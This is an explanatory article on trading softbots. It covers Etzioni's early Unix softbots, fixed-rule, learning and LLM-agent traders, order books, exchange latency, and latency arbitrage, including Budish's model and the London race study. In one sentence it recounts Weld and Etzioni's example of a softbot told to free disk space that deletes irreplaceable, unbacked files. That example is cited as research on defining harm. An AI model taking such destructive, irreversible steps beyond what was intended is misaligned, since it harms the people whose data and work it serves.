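# Softbots that make financial decisions in milliseconds

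## What is a softbot, and how does one trade?

A softbot, short for "software robot", is a program that observes a digital environment and acts in it without a person approving each action. Financial firms use softbots to quote prices, send and withdraw orders on exchanges, screen card payments for fraud, and close out loans whose collateral has lost value. The fastest softbots react in less than a thousandth of a second, and speed matters most in trading.

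### Where the word comes from

In the early 1990s Oren Etzioni and his colleagues at the University of Washington built programs that carried out tasks on Unix computers, and later across the internet. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a softbot as an agent that works in a software environment by "issuing commands and interpreting the environment's feedback". The vocabulary comes from robotics. A physical robot senses its surroundings through sensors and changes them through effectors, such as arms or wheels. A softbot uses commands for both. On a Unix machine, the command that lists a directory's files is a sensor, and the command that compresses a file is an effector.

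Users gave these softbots goals instead of step-by-step instructions. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of finding a researcher's email address. The lookup service requires the researcher's institution, so the softbot would first search bibliographic databases for one of his technical reports, take the institution from that, and then query the service. A planning algorithm assembles this sequence from a library that records what each command needs and what it does, so no programmer has to write it out in advance.

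Etzioni and colleagues listed eight properties of a softbot, including pursuing explicit goals, recovering from errors, learning and running continuously. The more of these properties a program has, they argued, the more useful it is to call it a softbot. Their own programs had only a few. A simple trading program does poorly on this list, since it may not plan, but it qualifies under the broader definition, which depends on whether the program acts without approval. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) distinguishes agents that are like backseat drivers, which make suggestions, from those that are like taxi drivers, which take you where you want to go. Software that recommends a trade and waits for a person to click is a backseat driver, so it falls outside the broader definition.

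In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to define harm precisely enough for a program to reason about it, and how a program could avoid harm without an impractical amount of computation. They also asked what a program should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. In one of their examples, a softbot told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

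### Three kinds of trading program

Trading softbots differ in where their strategy comes from.

In a program with fixed rules, people wrote the strategy. For example, a rule might raise the selling price of a fund by two cents whenever the price of the matching stock-index future rises by two cents. The rules can be complicated, and the numbers in them may come from a statistical model, but a person chose what the program does with those numbers.

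Some softbots learn to trade by trial and error. Their designers define success, typically as profit with some penalty for risk, and let the softbots try actions in a real or simulated market. The softbots then take the actions that succeed by this measure more often. The designers don't program rules for when to buy, and they may not be able to explain afterwards why a softbot bought.

An AI agent uses a large language model to make decisions. The model is trained on huge amounts of text and can also make plans and operate other software. The agent can read a company's accounts or a news story as well as a price feed. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides such an agent into four layers: one takes in data, one reasons about it, one forms a strategy, and one executes it under controls.

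Gong also sorts the history of financial automation into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic) and argues that they differ mainly in how much of the work the software takes over. These generations only loosely match the three kinds of program, because the middle one includes software that only predicts prices, which is not a trader until something acts on its predictions. Gong expects AI agents in the near term to work mostly as supervised assistants or as execution tools with tight limits, but an assistant that needs a person's approval for every trade is not a softbot, however capable its model.

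Firms can also combine different kinds of softbot. An AI agent could decide over a morning which shares to buy, while a fixed-rule program places the individual orders.

### The order book

Every trading softbot has the same basic sensor and effectors. The sensor is the stream of data that an exchange publishes about orders and trades. The effectors are a few types of message, which place, change or cancel orders.

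On almost all electronic markets, those messages are part of what economists call a continuous double auction, which Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues describe in *Too Fast Too Furious*. At any time, buyers can announce a price they will pay (a bid), sellers can announce a price they will accept (an ask), and anyone can accept a waiting offer at its quoted price. There is no auctioneer. The exchange's computer keeps the waiting offers in an order book, which lists bids from the highest down and asks from the lowest up.

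Suppose the book for one share holds three sell orders and three buy orders:

| Order | Price | Shares | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | $10.02 | 200 | 10:00:00.003 |
| Seller B | $10.02 | 300 | 10:00:00.007 |
| Seller C | $10.05 | 400 | 09:58:12.000 |
| Buyer X | $10.00 | 300 | 09:59:40.000 |
| Buyer Y | $9.99 | 200 | 09:57:03.000 |
| Buyer Z | $9.97 | 500 | 09:55:30.000 |

All six are limit orders, which are instructions to trade at a stated price or better and otherwise to wait. No trade happens yet because the highest bidder will pay $10.00 and the lowest-priced sellers want $10.02. This two-cent gap is called the spread.

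Now a market order arrives, an instruction to trade at once at the best prices available. It is an order to buy 600 shares. The exchange works down the list of sellers:

- 200 shares from A at $10.02
- 300 shares from B at $10.02
- 100 shares from C at $10.05

The buyer has paid $6,015, or $10.025 a share on average. A and B have sold all their shares and left the book, so the lowest ask is now $10.05, for C's remaining 300 shares. The spread has grown from two cents to five, and the next buyer must pay three cents more per share, although there has been no news about the company. The price moved only because the order was larger than the 500 shares on offer at the best price.

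If 50,000 shares had been on offer at $10.02, the same order would not have moved the price. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much.

A more careful buyer could have sent a limit order for 600 shares at $10.02. It would have taken the 500 shares from A and B, and the remaining 100 would have joined the book as a bid at $10.02. That would then have been the highest bid, and C's $10.05 the lowest ask. A third choice is an "immediate or cancel" order, which takes whatever is available at the limit price and cancels the rest.

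### Why the earlier order goes first

Suppose the incoming market order in the original book were for only 200 shares. A and B both offer at $10.02, so the exchange chooses between them by arrival time. A's order arrived four thousandths of a second before B's, so A sells all 200 shares and B sells none.

The rule exists because posting an offer first is risky. Once A has posted a price, anyone can take it, even if the price turns out to be wrong. If later offers at the same price had an equal claim to the next buyer, traders would have more reason to wait for someone else's offer and then match it. Share markets usually settle ties by who posted first, but some futures markets divide an incoming order among the waiting ones in proportion to their size.

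B can get ahead of A by offering a better price, say $10.01, which costs B a cent on every share. B can also be earlier next time, which costs nothing per share but requires faster equipment.

Traders can also cancel their own waiting orders, as long as nobody has accepted them yet. If a trader cancels an order and then posts the same offer again, it goes to the back of the queue at that price.

Cancellation matters most to market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. If Buyer X and Seller A are the same firm, and it buys 200 shares at $10.00 and sells 200 at $10.02, it earns the spread, a total of $4. That is worth doing only if the firm can repeat it thousands of times a day, in many stocks at once. Each time the price shifts, the firm has to cancel its old quotes and post new ones, so it sends far more messages than it makes trades.

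People once did this work by shouting on a trading floor. Cartlidge and colleagues describe an early sign that programs would take over, a 2001 experiment in which IBM researchers put human traders and trading programs into the same laboratory market. Even the faster version of the programs paused for a second before each chance to quote or trade, but the programs consistently did better than the people.

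### Who runs the programs

High-frequency trading is automated trading that depends on very fast reactions and holds positions only briefly. Most firms that specialise in it are not banks. In *Frenemies at the gates*, a Bank of England speech, Jackson (2026) calls them principal trading firms, which trade with their founders' and shareholders' capital. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulation pushed banks away from trading on their own account, and these firms expanded into that business. They have largely replaced banks as the core market makers in shares and exchange-traded funds on organised venues. In currencies and corporate debt, banks and these firms still compete.

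Some of the firms have become very large. In 2025 Jane Street took in $39.6 billion in net trading revenue and Hudson River Trading about $12.3 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul*, which cites Reuters. Citadel Securities had a record $12.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). These sums are a poor guide to how much the firms earn from speed, because the firms also hold investments for longer. For non-bank trading firms as a group, the strongest growth in 2025 came from proprietary trading and investment, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026).

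Their share of trading is a better measure. *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O'Connor, 2025) reports that non-bank market makers and high-frequency firms accounted for close to 45% of all US share volume, on and off exchanges, in 2025, based on data to August. O'Connor works for Liquidnet, a broker.

Japan has more detailed numbers because its law has required high-speed traders to register since 2018. There were 55 of them at the end of June 2025. The Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) puts their share of trading value on the Tokyo Stock Exchange at 32% to 37% in each month from January to June 2025. They sent around 75% of new orders and around 85% of cancellations, but took part in only 30% to 40% of executed orders. About nine in ten of their orders were ordinary orders, mainly limit orders, and most of the rest were immediate-or-cancel. They rarely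 used market orders.

Market making, which earns the spread, was only around 15% of high-speed trading value in Tokyo, even though that pattern looks like it. The Financial Services Agency sorts the trading by strategy and defines the strategies in the Japanese edition of its report, *高速取引行為の動向について* (2025). Around 45% was directional trading, which bets on where a price will go in the near future. Another 15% was arbitrage, which exploits price differences between related securities or between markets. The remaining quarter fitted none of these descriptions.

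Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market depend on how it is counted. An older study by the European Union's markets regulator put it at 24% of the value of share trading when counting only specialist firms, and at 43% when looking at behaviour stock by stock, which also captured investment banks, as WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reported. A third approach is to count by location. In India, servers next to the exchange's computers handled a record 43.4% of share turnover on the National Stock Exchange early in the financial year that began in April 2026, according to TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). But not everyone who rents space there is a high-speed trader. In Tokyo in June 2025, servers beside the exchange accounted for about 42% of trading value, and roughly a quarter of that came from other participants.

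### From a second to a nanosecond

No one on a trading floor would have noticed the four thousandths of a second between sellers A and B, but that is a long time for a softbot. Each unit in the table is one thousandth of the one above it, and the last column scales up the times so that a nanosecond lasts one second.

| Unit | Part of a second | Distance light travels | If a nanosecond lasted one second |
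|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 300,000 km | 32 years |
| Millisecond | one thousandth | 300 km | 11.6 days |
| Microsecond | one millionth | 300 m | 17 minutes |
| Nanosecond | one billionth | 30 cm | 1 second |

On the stretched scale, A reached the exchange 46 days before B. Distance also matters because no signal travels faster than light, so a trader 300 kilometres from an exchange cannot get an order there in less than a millisecond. Jackson notes that firms used to measure the delay in executing a trade in milliseconds and now measure it in microseconds and even nanoseconds.

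## Where do the milliseconds go in an automated trade?

An automated trade can take from tens of microseconds to several milliseconds, and distance accounts for most of the difference. Latency is the traders' term for the delay between an event and the arrival of a program's response.

### One trade, step by step

Suppose a softbot runs on a computer in the same building as an exchange, and an asset it trades changes price. The figures below come from two exchanges and several hardware tests, so adding them up does not give the time any real trade takes.

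1. The exchange publishes the change. Its matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, updates the order book, and a second program sends the update to subscribers. At CME, the Chicago futures exchange, the median delay between the two was 86 microseconds in quiet moments, as Maciejewski found in *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026).
2. The message travels. In the data centre that houses Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, this takes about 2 microseconds, according to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025).
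3. The softbot reads the message and updates its own copy of the order book. Maciejewski's software took about 1 microsecond at the median on live CME data.
4. The softbot decides. In October 2019 STAC (2019), which audits tests of trading technology, timed a specialised chip that read a CME message, applied a minimal rule and began sending an order. It needed at most 0.789 microseconds for all of this.
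5. The order goes through pre-trade checks, automatic tests of its size, its value and how far its price is from the market. In the 2010s a supplier called NanoSpeed advertised a chip that did this in under half a microsecond for London orders, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE*. Its version for CME took under 60 nanoseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA*.
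6. The order travels to the exchange, which takes another 2 microseconds or so at Eurex.
7. The exchange matches the order. At Eurex in 2025, an order took a median of about 12 microseconds to get from the exchange's network card to the matching engine, which then gave it a place in the queue or paired it with a waiting offer.

The times for the last two steps are consistent with a newer figure from Deutsche Börse's *25 Years of IPO* (2026), which puts the median time to place an order at roughly 15 microseconds.

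An automated trade spends most of its time in the exchange's equipment. In February 2025, Deutsche Börse measured firms' reaction times, from a price update passing one of its switches to a trader's order arriving at another. The signals needed at least 2,787 nanoseconds to get through the exchange's own cables and switches. For the most active products, around ten firms had reaction times under 2,830 nanoseconds, within 43 nanoseconds of that minimum. Firms can't shorten the exchange's part, so they compete to shorten the rest.

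### Why the computers stand beside the exchange

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so each kilometre adds about 5 microseconds. If a firm were one kilometre from the exchange, the signal would take about 10 microseconds to go there and back, more than three times the whole 2,787 nanoseconds. Exchanges therefore rent out space in their own data centres, which is called colocation. At Eurex, connections without colocation take at least 50 microseconds one way.

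Cable length still matters inside the building. Deutsche Börse keeps the cables that connect traders to the exchange within 35 centimetres of each other in length, so a firm gains nothing from having its computer in the nearest room. The travel times differ by at most 1.75 nanoseconds.

### Rules built into a chip

An ordinary processor loses time fetching instructions from memory and switching among tasks. To avoid these delays, firms put simple rules on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange. The rules become part of the wiring, so the circuits turn incoming data directly into orders.

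The trading technology company Exegy and the chip maker AMD announced a record of 13.9 nanoseconds for such a system in June 2024 (Exegy, 2024). Light travels about four metres in that time. STAC explains that the clock in this test starts when the last bit of data needed for a decision arrives and stops when the first bit of the order leaves. The test mainly measures how fast a system can get data in and out, so a real strategy would take longer.

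The price and quantity in a market-data message can arrive as much as 100 nanoseconds after the message starts. At Eurex, the first bytes of an order secured its place on the path to the next switch, so some firms began sending orders before they had read the price. Many of these orders turned out to be useless, and they put a heavy load on the exchange. In July 2020, Eurex gave traders a special address for unwanted messages. A firm can now start sending an order, read more of the update, and, if the order is unwanted, change its destination to that address while it is still being sent. The first switch then discards the message. According to Deutsche Börse, this greatly reduced the number of messages reaching the matching engines.

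Pre-trade checks moved into chips for the same reason. A US regulation, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market, and software checks slowed the orders. By September 2012 suppliers were selling chips that ran the checks in nanoseconds, as Flanagan (2012) reported in *Markets Media*.

Fast hardware limits how complicated a rule can be, because it has little memory and allows only certain operations. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues at Oxford, 2026) describes a small price-prediction model that runs inside a network switch. The switch used the model's prediction when its confidence was high and otherwise passed the data to a larger model on a server. The switch handled about 45% of the traffic by itself, and the error rate differed by only about 3% on average from the server's alone.

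A simple rule can also earn more than a clever one just because it is faster. In *Time Matters* (2021), Hanifan, Watson and colleagues compared trading programs in a simulated market where the longer a program took to calculate, the later it could act. One program always offered a price slightly better than the best in the order book. Another, which researchers had previously called the best published strategy, estimated where the price would settle and adapted its offers. With calculation time included, the simple program did better.

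### From Chicago to New Jersey

Computers beside an exchange still have to wait for news from elsewhere. The busiest route in the United States runs between CME's data centre near Chicago, where futures on the S&P 500 share index trade, and the stock exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. Futures prices tend to move first. From 2010 to 2012, about 20% of trading in SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, was a direct response to price changes in Chicago, according to *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013).

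The distance is about 1,180 kilometres, and the speed of light sets the shortest possible journey:

- Through air, at 300 kilometres per millisecond: 1,180 ÷ 300 = 3.9 milliseconds
- Through glass, at 200 kilometres per millisecond: 1,180 ÷ 200 = 5.9 milliseconds

Real fibre takes longer because it follows roads, railways and rivers instead of a straight line. Microwave signals arrive sooner because they travel through air at almost the full speed of light, between towers that stand close to the straight line.

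Laughlin and colleagues tracked this change through 558 days of trading records. Whenever the futures price moved, they counted the SPY orders that traders added and withdrew on Nasdaq in each millisecond. The response came about 3 milliseconds sooner at the end of the period than at the start. In *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (2020), Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues later used radio licences to reconstruct the microwave networks and estimate their speed.

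| Connection | One-way time |
|---|---|
| Best fibre, April 2010 | 7.25–7.95 ms |
| New, straighter fibre, from August 2010 | about 6.65 ms |
| Microwave networks licensed by early 2013 | 4.2–5.2 ms (estimate) |
| Fastest microwave network, April 2020 | 3.96 ms (estimate) |

The straighter fibre reportedly cost about $300 million. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that a microwave link, which was faster, cost $8 million on average.

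By 2020 the fastest network to one of the New Jersey data centres was within 7 microseconds of the physical limit, and its closest rival was 0.4 microseconds behind. These estimates leave out the delay in the radios on each tower. Quincy, a company that sells data over such a network, reported a delay of 3.982 milliseconds from rack to rack on a similar route, according to WatersTechnology's *Quincy*.

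Bad weather weakens microwave signals, especially over long gaps between towers and at high frequencies. This may be why slower networks survive. Webline Holdings was 10 microseconds slower than the leader on the same route, but it might be faster on a rainy day because more of its links had a fast detour. For 85% of its links, a detour kept the whole journey within 5% of the light-speed minimum, compared with 54% for the leader.

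The signal usually travels from the last tower to the data centre by cable. Firms can use hollow-core fibre for this stretch, as Laser Focus World's *Hollow-core fiber gives high-frequency traders an edge* describes. Light in this fibre travels through air instead of glass, which makes it about 50% faster, according to Lightwave's *Hollow Core Fiber*, and so cuts the delay by at least a third.

### How people and language models compare

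In laboratory tests, people typically take 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button after a light comes on. They take longer when they have to choose between buttons, and longer still when they have to read something first. In 250 milliseconds, a signal could travel from Chicago to New Jersey and back about 30 times. In the same time, a program that sent Eurex orders one after another, at 15 microseconds each, could place more than 16,000 orders.

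Large language models are also slow by these standards. They produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a calculation involving billions of numbers. Online services usually take from a few tenths of a second to a few seconds to begin an answer, and a model that reasons first can take minutes. Even at 1,000 tokens a second, a 20-token answer would take 20 milliseconds, and a single millisecond is long enough to place more than 60 orders at Eurex.

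The size of the model causes the delay, and much smaller neural networks can be very fast. In April 2026 STAC published an audited test of one that answered in less than 2 microseconds 99% of the time, according to a comment on NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets*. An AI agent would therefore react to a price more slowly than that network, but the network processes a series of numbers and cannot read a news story.

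### Slowest when the market is busiest

A median latency of 15 microseconds is a poor guide to latency when speed matters most. An older Deutsche Börse presentation divides latency into a base delay common to every order, random variation, and queueing. The random variation was small, with most cancellations taking between 18 and 24 microseconds to get from the exchange's gateway to the matching engine.

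Queueing can add much more. In 2025 the network cards at Eurex could take in about 8,000 messages per millisecond, but the matching engine could start processing only about 300. If 150 orders arrive almost together, the last one waits about half a millisecond, or about 40 times the usual 12 microseconds. In one of Deutsche Börse's examples, such a burst followed a large trade. A market maker would want to cancel its old quotes quickly after a trade like that, but the cancellations have to wait in the same queue.

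News leaving an exchange can also get stuck. CME's matching engine can process transactions less than a microsecond apart, but the program that publishes them sends at most one packet of data every 7.5 microseconds or so. Maciejewski measured how long transactions in futures on the Nasdaq-100 index waited for publication, depending on how many others came just before them:

| Other transactions in the previous 50 µs | Share of all transactions | Median delay | Slowest 1% took longer than |
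|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 86 µs | 2.9 ms |
| 1 | 24.1% | 113 µs | 3.5 ms |
| 2–3 | 13.8% | 205 µs | 4.4 ms |
| 4–7 | 3.8% | 406 µs | 6.8 ms |
| 8–15 | 0.4% | 912 µs | 15.0 ms |

The overall median delay is about 100 microseconds, and the busiest moments barely affect it because they contain a small share of the transactions. But in those moments, every softbot works from an order book that is typically almost a millisecond out of date, however fast its own hardware.

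A slow softbot then adds a queue of its own. If it takes 10 microseconds to handle each packet, and 100 packets arrive 7.5 microseconds apart, it falls another 2.5 microseconds behind with each one and ends up about 250 microseconds late. A softbot that needs only 7 microseconds per packet never falls behind, although on a quiet day the two would seem almost equally fast.

### Which trade came first?

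Within one exchange, the order of events is clear because the matching engine processes orders one at a time. Across exchanges, the apparent order depends on where you are. Suppose a trade happens in Chicago at exactly 10:00, and another in New Jersey 2 milliseconds later. News of a trade takes 3.9 milliseconds to travel between them, so a computer in New Jersey receives news of the New Jersey trade first, while one in Chicago receives news of the Chicago trade first. Only timestamps from synchronized clocks can show which trade happened first. If the New Jersey clock were 3 milliseconds slow, the timestamps would put the trades in the wrong order.

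Computers can synchronise their clocks by sending each other messages. Suppose clock A sends a message at 0 nanoseconds, and clock B reads 130 when it arrives. B replies when it reads 200, and A reads 170 when the reply arrives. The first message seems to have taken 130 nanoseconds and the reply minus 30. If the journey takes equally long both ways, the true journey time is the average, 50 nanoseconds, and B must be 80 nanoseconds ahead. If one direction is slower, the estimate of B's lead is wrong by half the difference between the two journey times.

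This is the principle behind the Precision Time Protocol. The version that Deutsche Börse offers traders is accurate to 50 nanoseconds. Its own network uses White Rabbit, a system first developed at the physics laboratory CERN that keeps clocks within about 1 nanosecond of each other. Clocks in different cities can take their time from GPS satellites, to within about 50 nanoseconds.

Using GPS timestamps from Chicago, Laughlin and colleagues noticed that some orders in New Jersey seemed to respond to Chicago prices in less than 3.93 milliseconds, faster than light could have carried the prices there. They suggested that programs in New Jersey were predicting the price changes, or that firms were using synchronised clocks to send orders to both places at once.

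## Why does being slightly faster than a rival earn money?

A fast trader can earn money by accepting an offer whose price is out of date before its owner withdraws it. Traders call such an offer a stale quote. Economists call the practice latency arbitrage, and traders often call it sniping.

### One stale quote

Suppose a market maker is offering to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 and to sell 1,000 at $100.01, and everyone agrees that a share is worth $100.00. Then public news raises the value to $100.05, and the offer to sell is four cents too cheap. The market maker sends a message to cancel it. Two rivals send immediate-or-cancel orders to buy at $100.01. All three messages reach the exchange within a microsecond:

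| Arrival | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 µs | Rival A: buy 1,000 at $100.01 | Buys all 1,000 |
| 0.4 µs | Market maker: cancel the offer | Too late |
| 1.0 µs | Rival B: buy 1,000 at $100.01 | Nothing left, so the order expires |

Rival A has paid $100,010 for shares worth $100,050, a gain of $40, and the market maker has lost the same amount. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so Rival B earns nothing because its order arrived just after A's. B understood the news just as well as A and may have spent just as much on equipment.

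If the cancellation had arrived first, nobody would have traded and the market maker would have kept its $40. Speed is therefore worth as much to the market maker as to each sniper. But the market maker has only one message, which has to arrive before all the snipers' messages.

### Why the spread stays open when everyone sees the same news

Traditional theories explain part of the spread by private information. A market maker sometimes loses money to traders who know more about the company, so it charges everyone a little extra to cover those losses. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim excluded private information from their model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). In the model, all trading firms see the same news at the same moment, agree on what it means, and can hold shares at no cost. Competition among them still doesn't push the spread to zero.

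Investors arrive at random, wanting to buy or sell for reasons of their own, and each pays the market maker half the spread. News also arrives at random. When it moves the value far enough, the market maker tries to cancel and every other firm tries to snipe. Any firm can choose either role, so the spread settles where both roles pay equally well:

λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

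The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is what stale quotes are worth to snipers.

- λ_invest is how often investors arrive.
- s is the spread, so s/2 is the distance from a share's value to either quote.
- λ_jump is how often public news moves the value.
- J is the size of the move, up or down.
- Pr(J > s/2) is the probability that the move is large enough to make a quote worth sniping. If the value rises by only half a cent, an offer at $100.01 is still above it.
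- E(J − s/2 | J > s/2) is the average profit per share on the moves that are large enough.

Suppose four investors arrive per minute, and news comes once a minute and always moves the value by five cents. Every move exceeds half the spread, so the probability is 1. In cents, the condition becomes 4 · s/2 = 5 − s/2, which gives s/2 = 1. The spread is therefore two cents, as in the example above. If each investor trades 1,000 shares, the market maker collects 4 × $10 = $40 a minute, and the stale quote that appears once a minute is also worth $40.

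The condition counts the whole $40, even though the market maker sometimes cancels in time, because market making must earn as much as sniping. Suppose five firms compete and each is equally likely to be first. The market maker loses $40 four times in five, or $32 a minute on average, which leaves $8 of its income. Each of the four snipers wins $40 one time in five, which also averages $8 a minute. With ten firms, both roles would earn $4. Adding firms reduces each firm's share but doesn't change the spread.

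A market maker that cut its spread to one cent would collect only $20 a minute from investors, while the sniper's prize would rise to $45. With five firms, it would lose $36 a minute to snipers, for a net loss of $16 a minute, so it would do better to stop quoting and become a sniper.

The same reasoning explains why few shares may be on offer at the best price. Suppose only one investor in four wants a second 1,000 shares. Snipers will take that second lot whenever its price goes stale, but only one investor a minute will buy it. The condition for these shares is s/2 = 5 − s/2, so the market maker has to offer them at $100.025 instead of $100.01. Investors therefore pay more per share for large orders, even though nobody in the model has secret information.

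### Why spending on speed doesn't use up the prize

Budish and colleagues then let firms pay to see the news slightly earlier. If one firm pays and the rest do not, it wins every race and takes the whole $40 a minute. The others have to pay as well or give up. Once they have all paid, they are equally fast again and competing for the same $40. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

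Faster equipment shortens the time a quote stays stale, but it doesn't change how often news arrives or how far news moves an asset's value, which determine the prize. If the prize is $40 a minute and keeping up costs each firm $8 a minute, five firms can compete and break even. If the cost halves, ten can. Either way, the firms spend $40 a minute in total, which investors pay through the spread.

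To test this, Budish and colleagues compared the two prices behind the Chicago to New Jersey race, those of S&P 500 futures and the SPY fund. Over an hour or a minute, the two move almost exactly together. But in 2011 the correlation between their price changes was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and less than 0.01 over one millisecond, where 1 would mean that they moved in step and 0 that their movements were unrelated. Part of this drop in correlation is unavoidable, because a price change in Chicago cannot affect New Jersey for almost four milliseconds. Until the second price moves, though, whoever hears about the first change soonest can trade on the difference.

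The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit per opportunity barely changed over those years, except for an increase during the financial crisis. Competition made the race much faster but no less valuable, as the model predicts. Budish and colleagues estimated that arbitrage in this one pair of instruments was worth about $75 million a year.

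Generalizing from one pair to the whole market is hard. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) looks for other stale quotes in price records. It counts an opportunity whenever the midpoint between the best bid and ask jumps more than a cent above the previous ask, or more than a cent below the previous bid. The jump from $100.00 to $100.05 would count. But an order book records only events that change it. Rival B's order changed nothing, so the book would show a single purchase and no sign of a race.

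### Counting races in London

The losers do leave a trace in the messages between traders and the exchange. The exchange tells a trader when an immediate-or-cancel order expires because there was nothing to buy, or when a cancellation fails because it came too late. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain all such messages from the London Stock Exchange for the companies in the FTSE 350 index. The data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) analysed them in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*.

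They counted a race when four things were true:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one tried to trade, and the others tried to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They acted at the same time.

The last condition needs a definition, since no two messages arrive at exactly the same time if the clock is precise enough. Aquilina and colleagues counted two messages as simultaneous if the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. Their window was the time the exchange needed to answer the first message plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction to such an answer in the data. Anyone who arrived within that window must have been responding to something else, presumably the same news. The window averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

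By this definition, an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Shares in smaller companies had about 70. These are far too many to be coincidences. If relevant messages had arrived at random, two would have landed on the same side of the book within 200 microseconds of each other only 1.4 times a day in a typical FTSE 100 share.

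The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange second, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays inside its equipment. The races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and 22% of the trading value changed hands in that time.

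### Who wins and who pays

Six firms won 82% of the races, and one of the same six usually sent the first message that failed. Firms that are fast enough to compete still lose some races, but slower firms almost never win. Around that time, the head of an American high-frequency trading firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States.

Four of the six were mainly snipers. In races, they did 57% of the trading that accepted waiting offers, but owned only 11% of the offers taken. The other two accepted many offers and also had many of their own taken. Everyone outside the top six owned 58% of the offers taken.

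In London, a cancellation won only about one race in ten. The top six firms tried to cancel in about 35% of the races where they had an offer at stake, and everyone else in under 8%. In the basic model, by contrast, the market maker is as fast as its rivals and tries to cancel every time. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower firm realizes its quote is stale, it has already been told that someone has taken it.

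The model still works with slow market makers. In the numerical example, a market maker that never cancels in time loses the full $40 a minute, which the fast firms share. It also collects $40 from investors, so it breaks even at the same two-cent spread.

The London data also show how much races cost market makers. Ten seconds after a trade in a race, the owner of the offer had lost an average of 1.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the trade's value. Outside races, owners gained about 0.2 basis points. The fastest firms lost nearly as much as the others when someone sniped them.

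### Two pounds at a time

An average race in a FTSE 100 share was worth about £2, or half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change). Only a tenth of races were worth more than about £8. Aquilina and colleagues calculated these values by comparing the price in the race with the middle of the spread ten seconds later.

About a fifth of races were unprofitable for the winner a second later, so the news behind them can't have been as clear as in the model, where everyone knows the new value exactly. Winning a race was still a much safer bet than most fast trading. The head of Virtu, a large high-frequency firm, has said that only 51% to 52% of its trades make money.

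There were about 71,000 races a day across the 350 companies, and the small sums added up to £132,000 a day. That is 0.42 basis points of everything traded, or £42 for every £1 million. Aquilina and colleagues call this the latency arbitrage tax. They estimate that eliminating such races, for example by trading in frequent auctions, would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. In the simple model, the spread would disappear without races, but in London most of the spread has other causes, including traders who know more than the market maker.

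### How solid is the $5 billion?

The study's best-known estimate is that latency arbitrage in shares is worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. Aquilina and colleagues multiplied the London tax rate by the value of trading on the world's stock exchanges. This gives $4.8 billion for 2018, or $4.7 billion after allowing for how much prices moved. With the same allowance, it gives $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile.

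The calculation assumes that snipers take the same share of trading everywhere as they did in London. That share was roughly steady from day to day within the London data, where trading volume alone explained 81% of the variation in daily race profits, but this is weak evidence about other countries. Nearly 60% of the 2018 estimate comes from American exchanges, where the true rate may well be higher because the same stock trades in many places at once and a price change in one can make quotes stale in all the others. Another 13% comes from Shanghai and Shenzhen, where investors can't sell most shares on the day they buy them, which makes it harder to take a quick profit.

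The total leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, some of which have very closely linked prices. It also leaves out private trading venues. On the other hand, some exchanges' volume figures include opening and closing auctions, where this kind of race doesn't happen.

The definition of a race matters even more than these gaps. Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis with different time windows and different minimum numbers of participants:

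| Definition of a race | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all trading value | Tax (basis points) | Saving if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more within 50 µs | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Three or more within the main window | 229 | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| Main definition | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| Two or more within 500 µs | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Two or more within 3 ms | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

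The lowest tax rate implies $2.3 billion for 2018 and the highest implies $8.4 billion. A short window misses races between firms with different equipment. A 3-millisecond window includes them, but it leaves enough time for the second firm to react to the first, or to other news.

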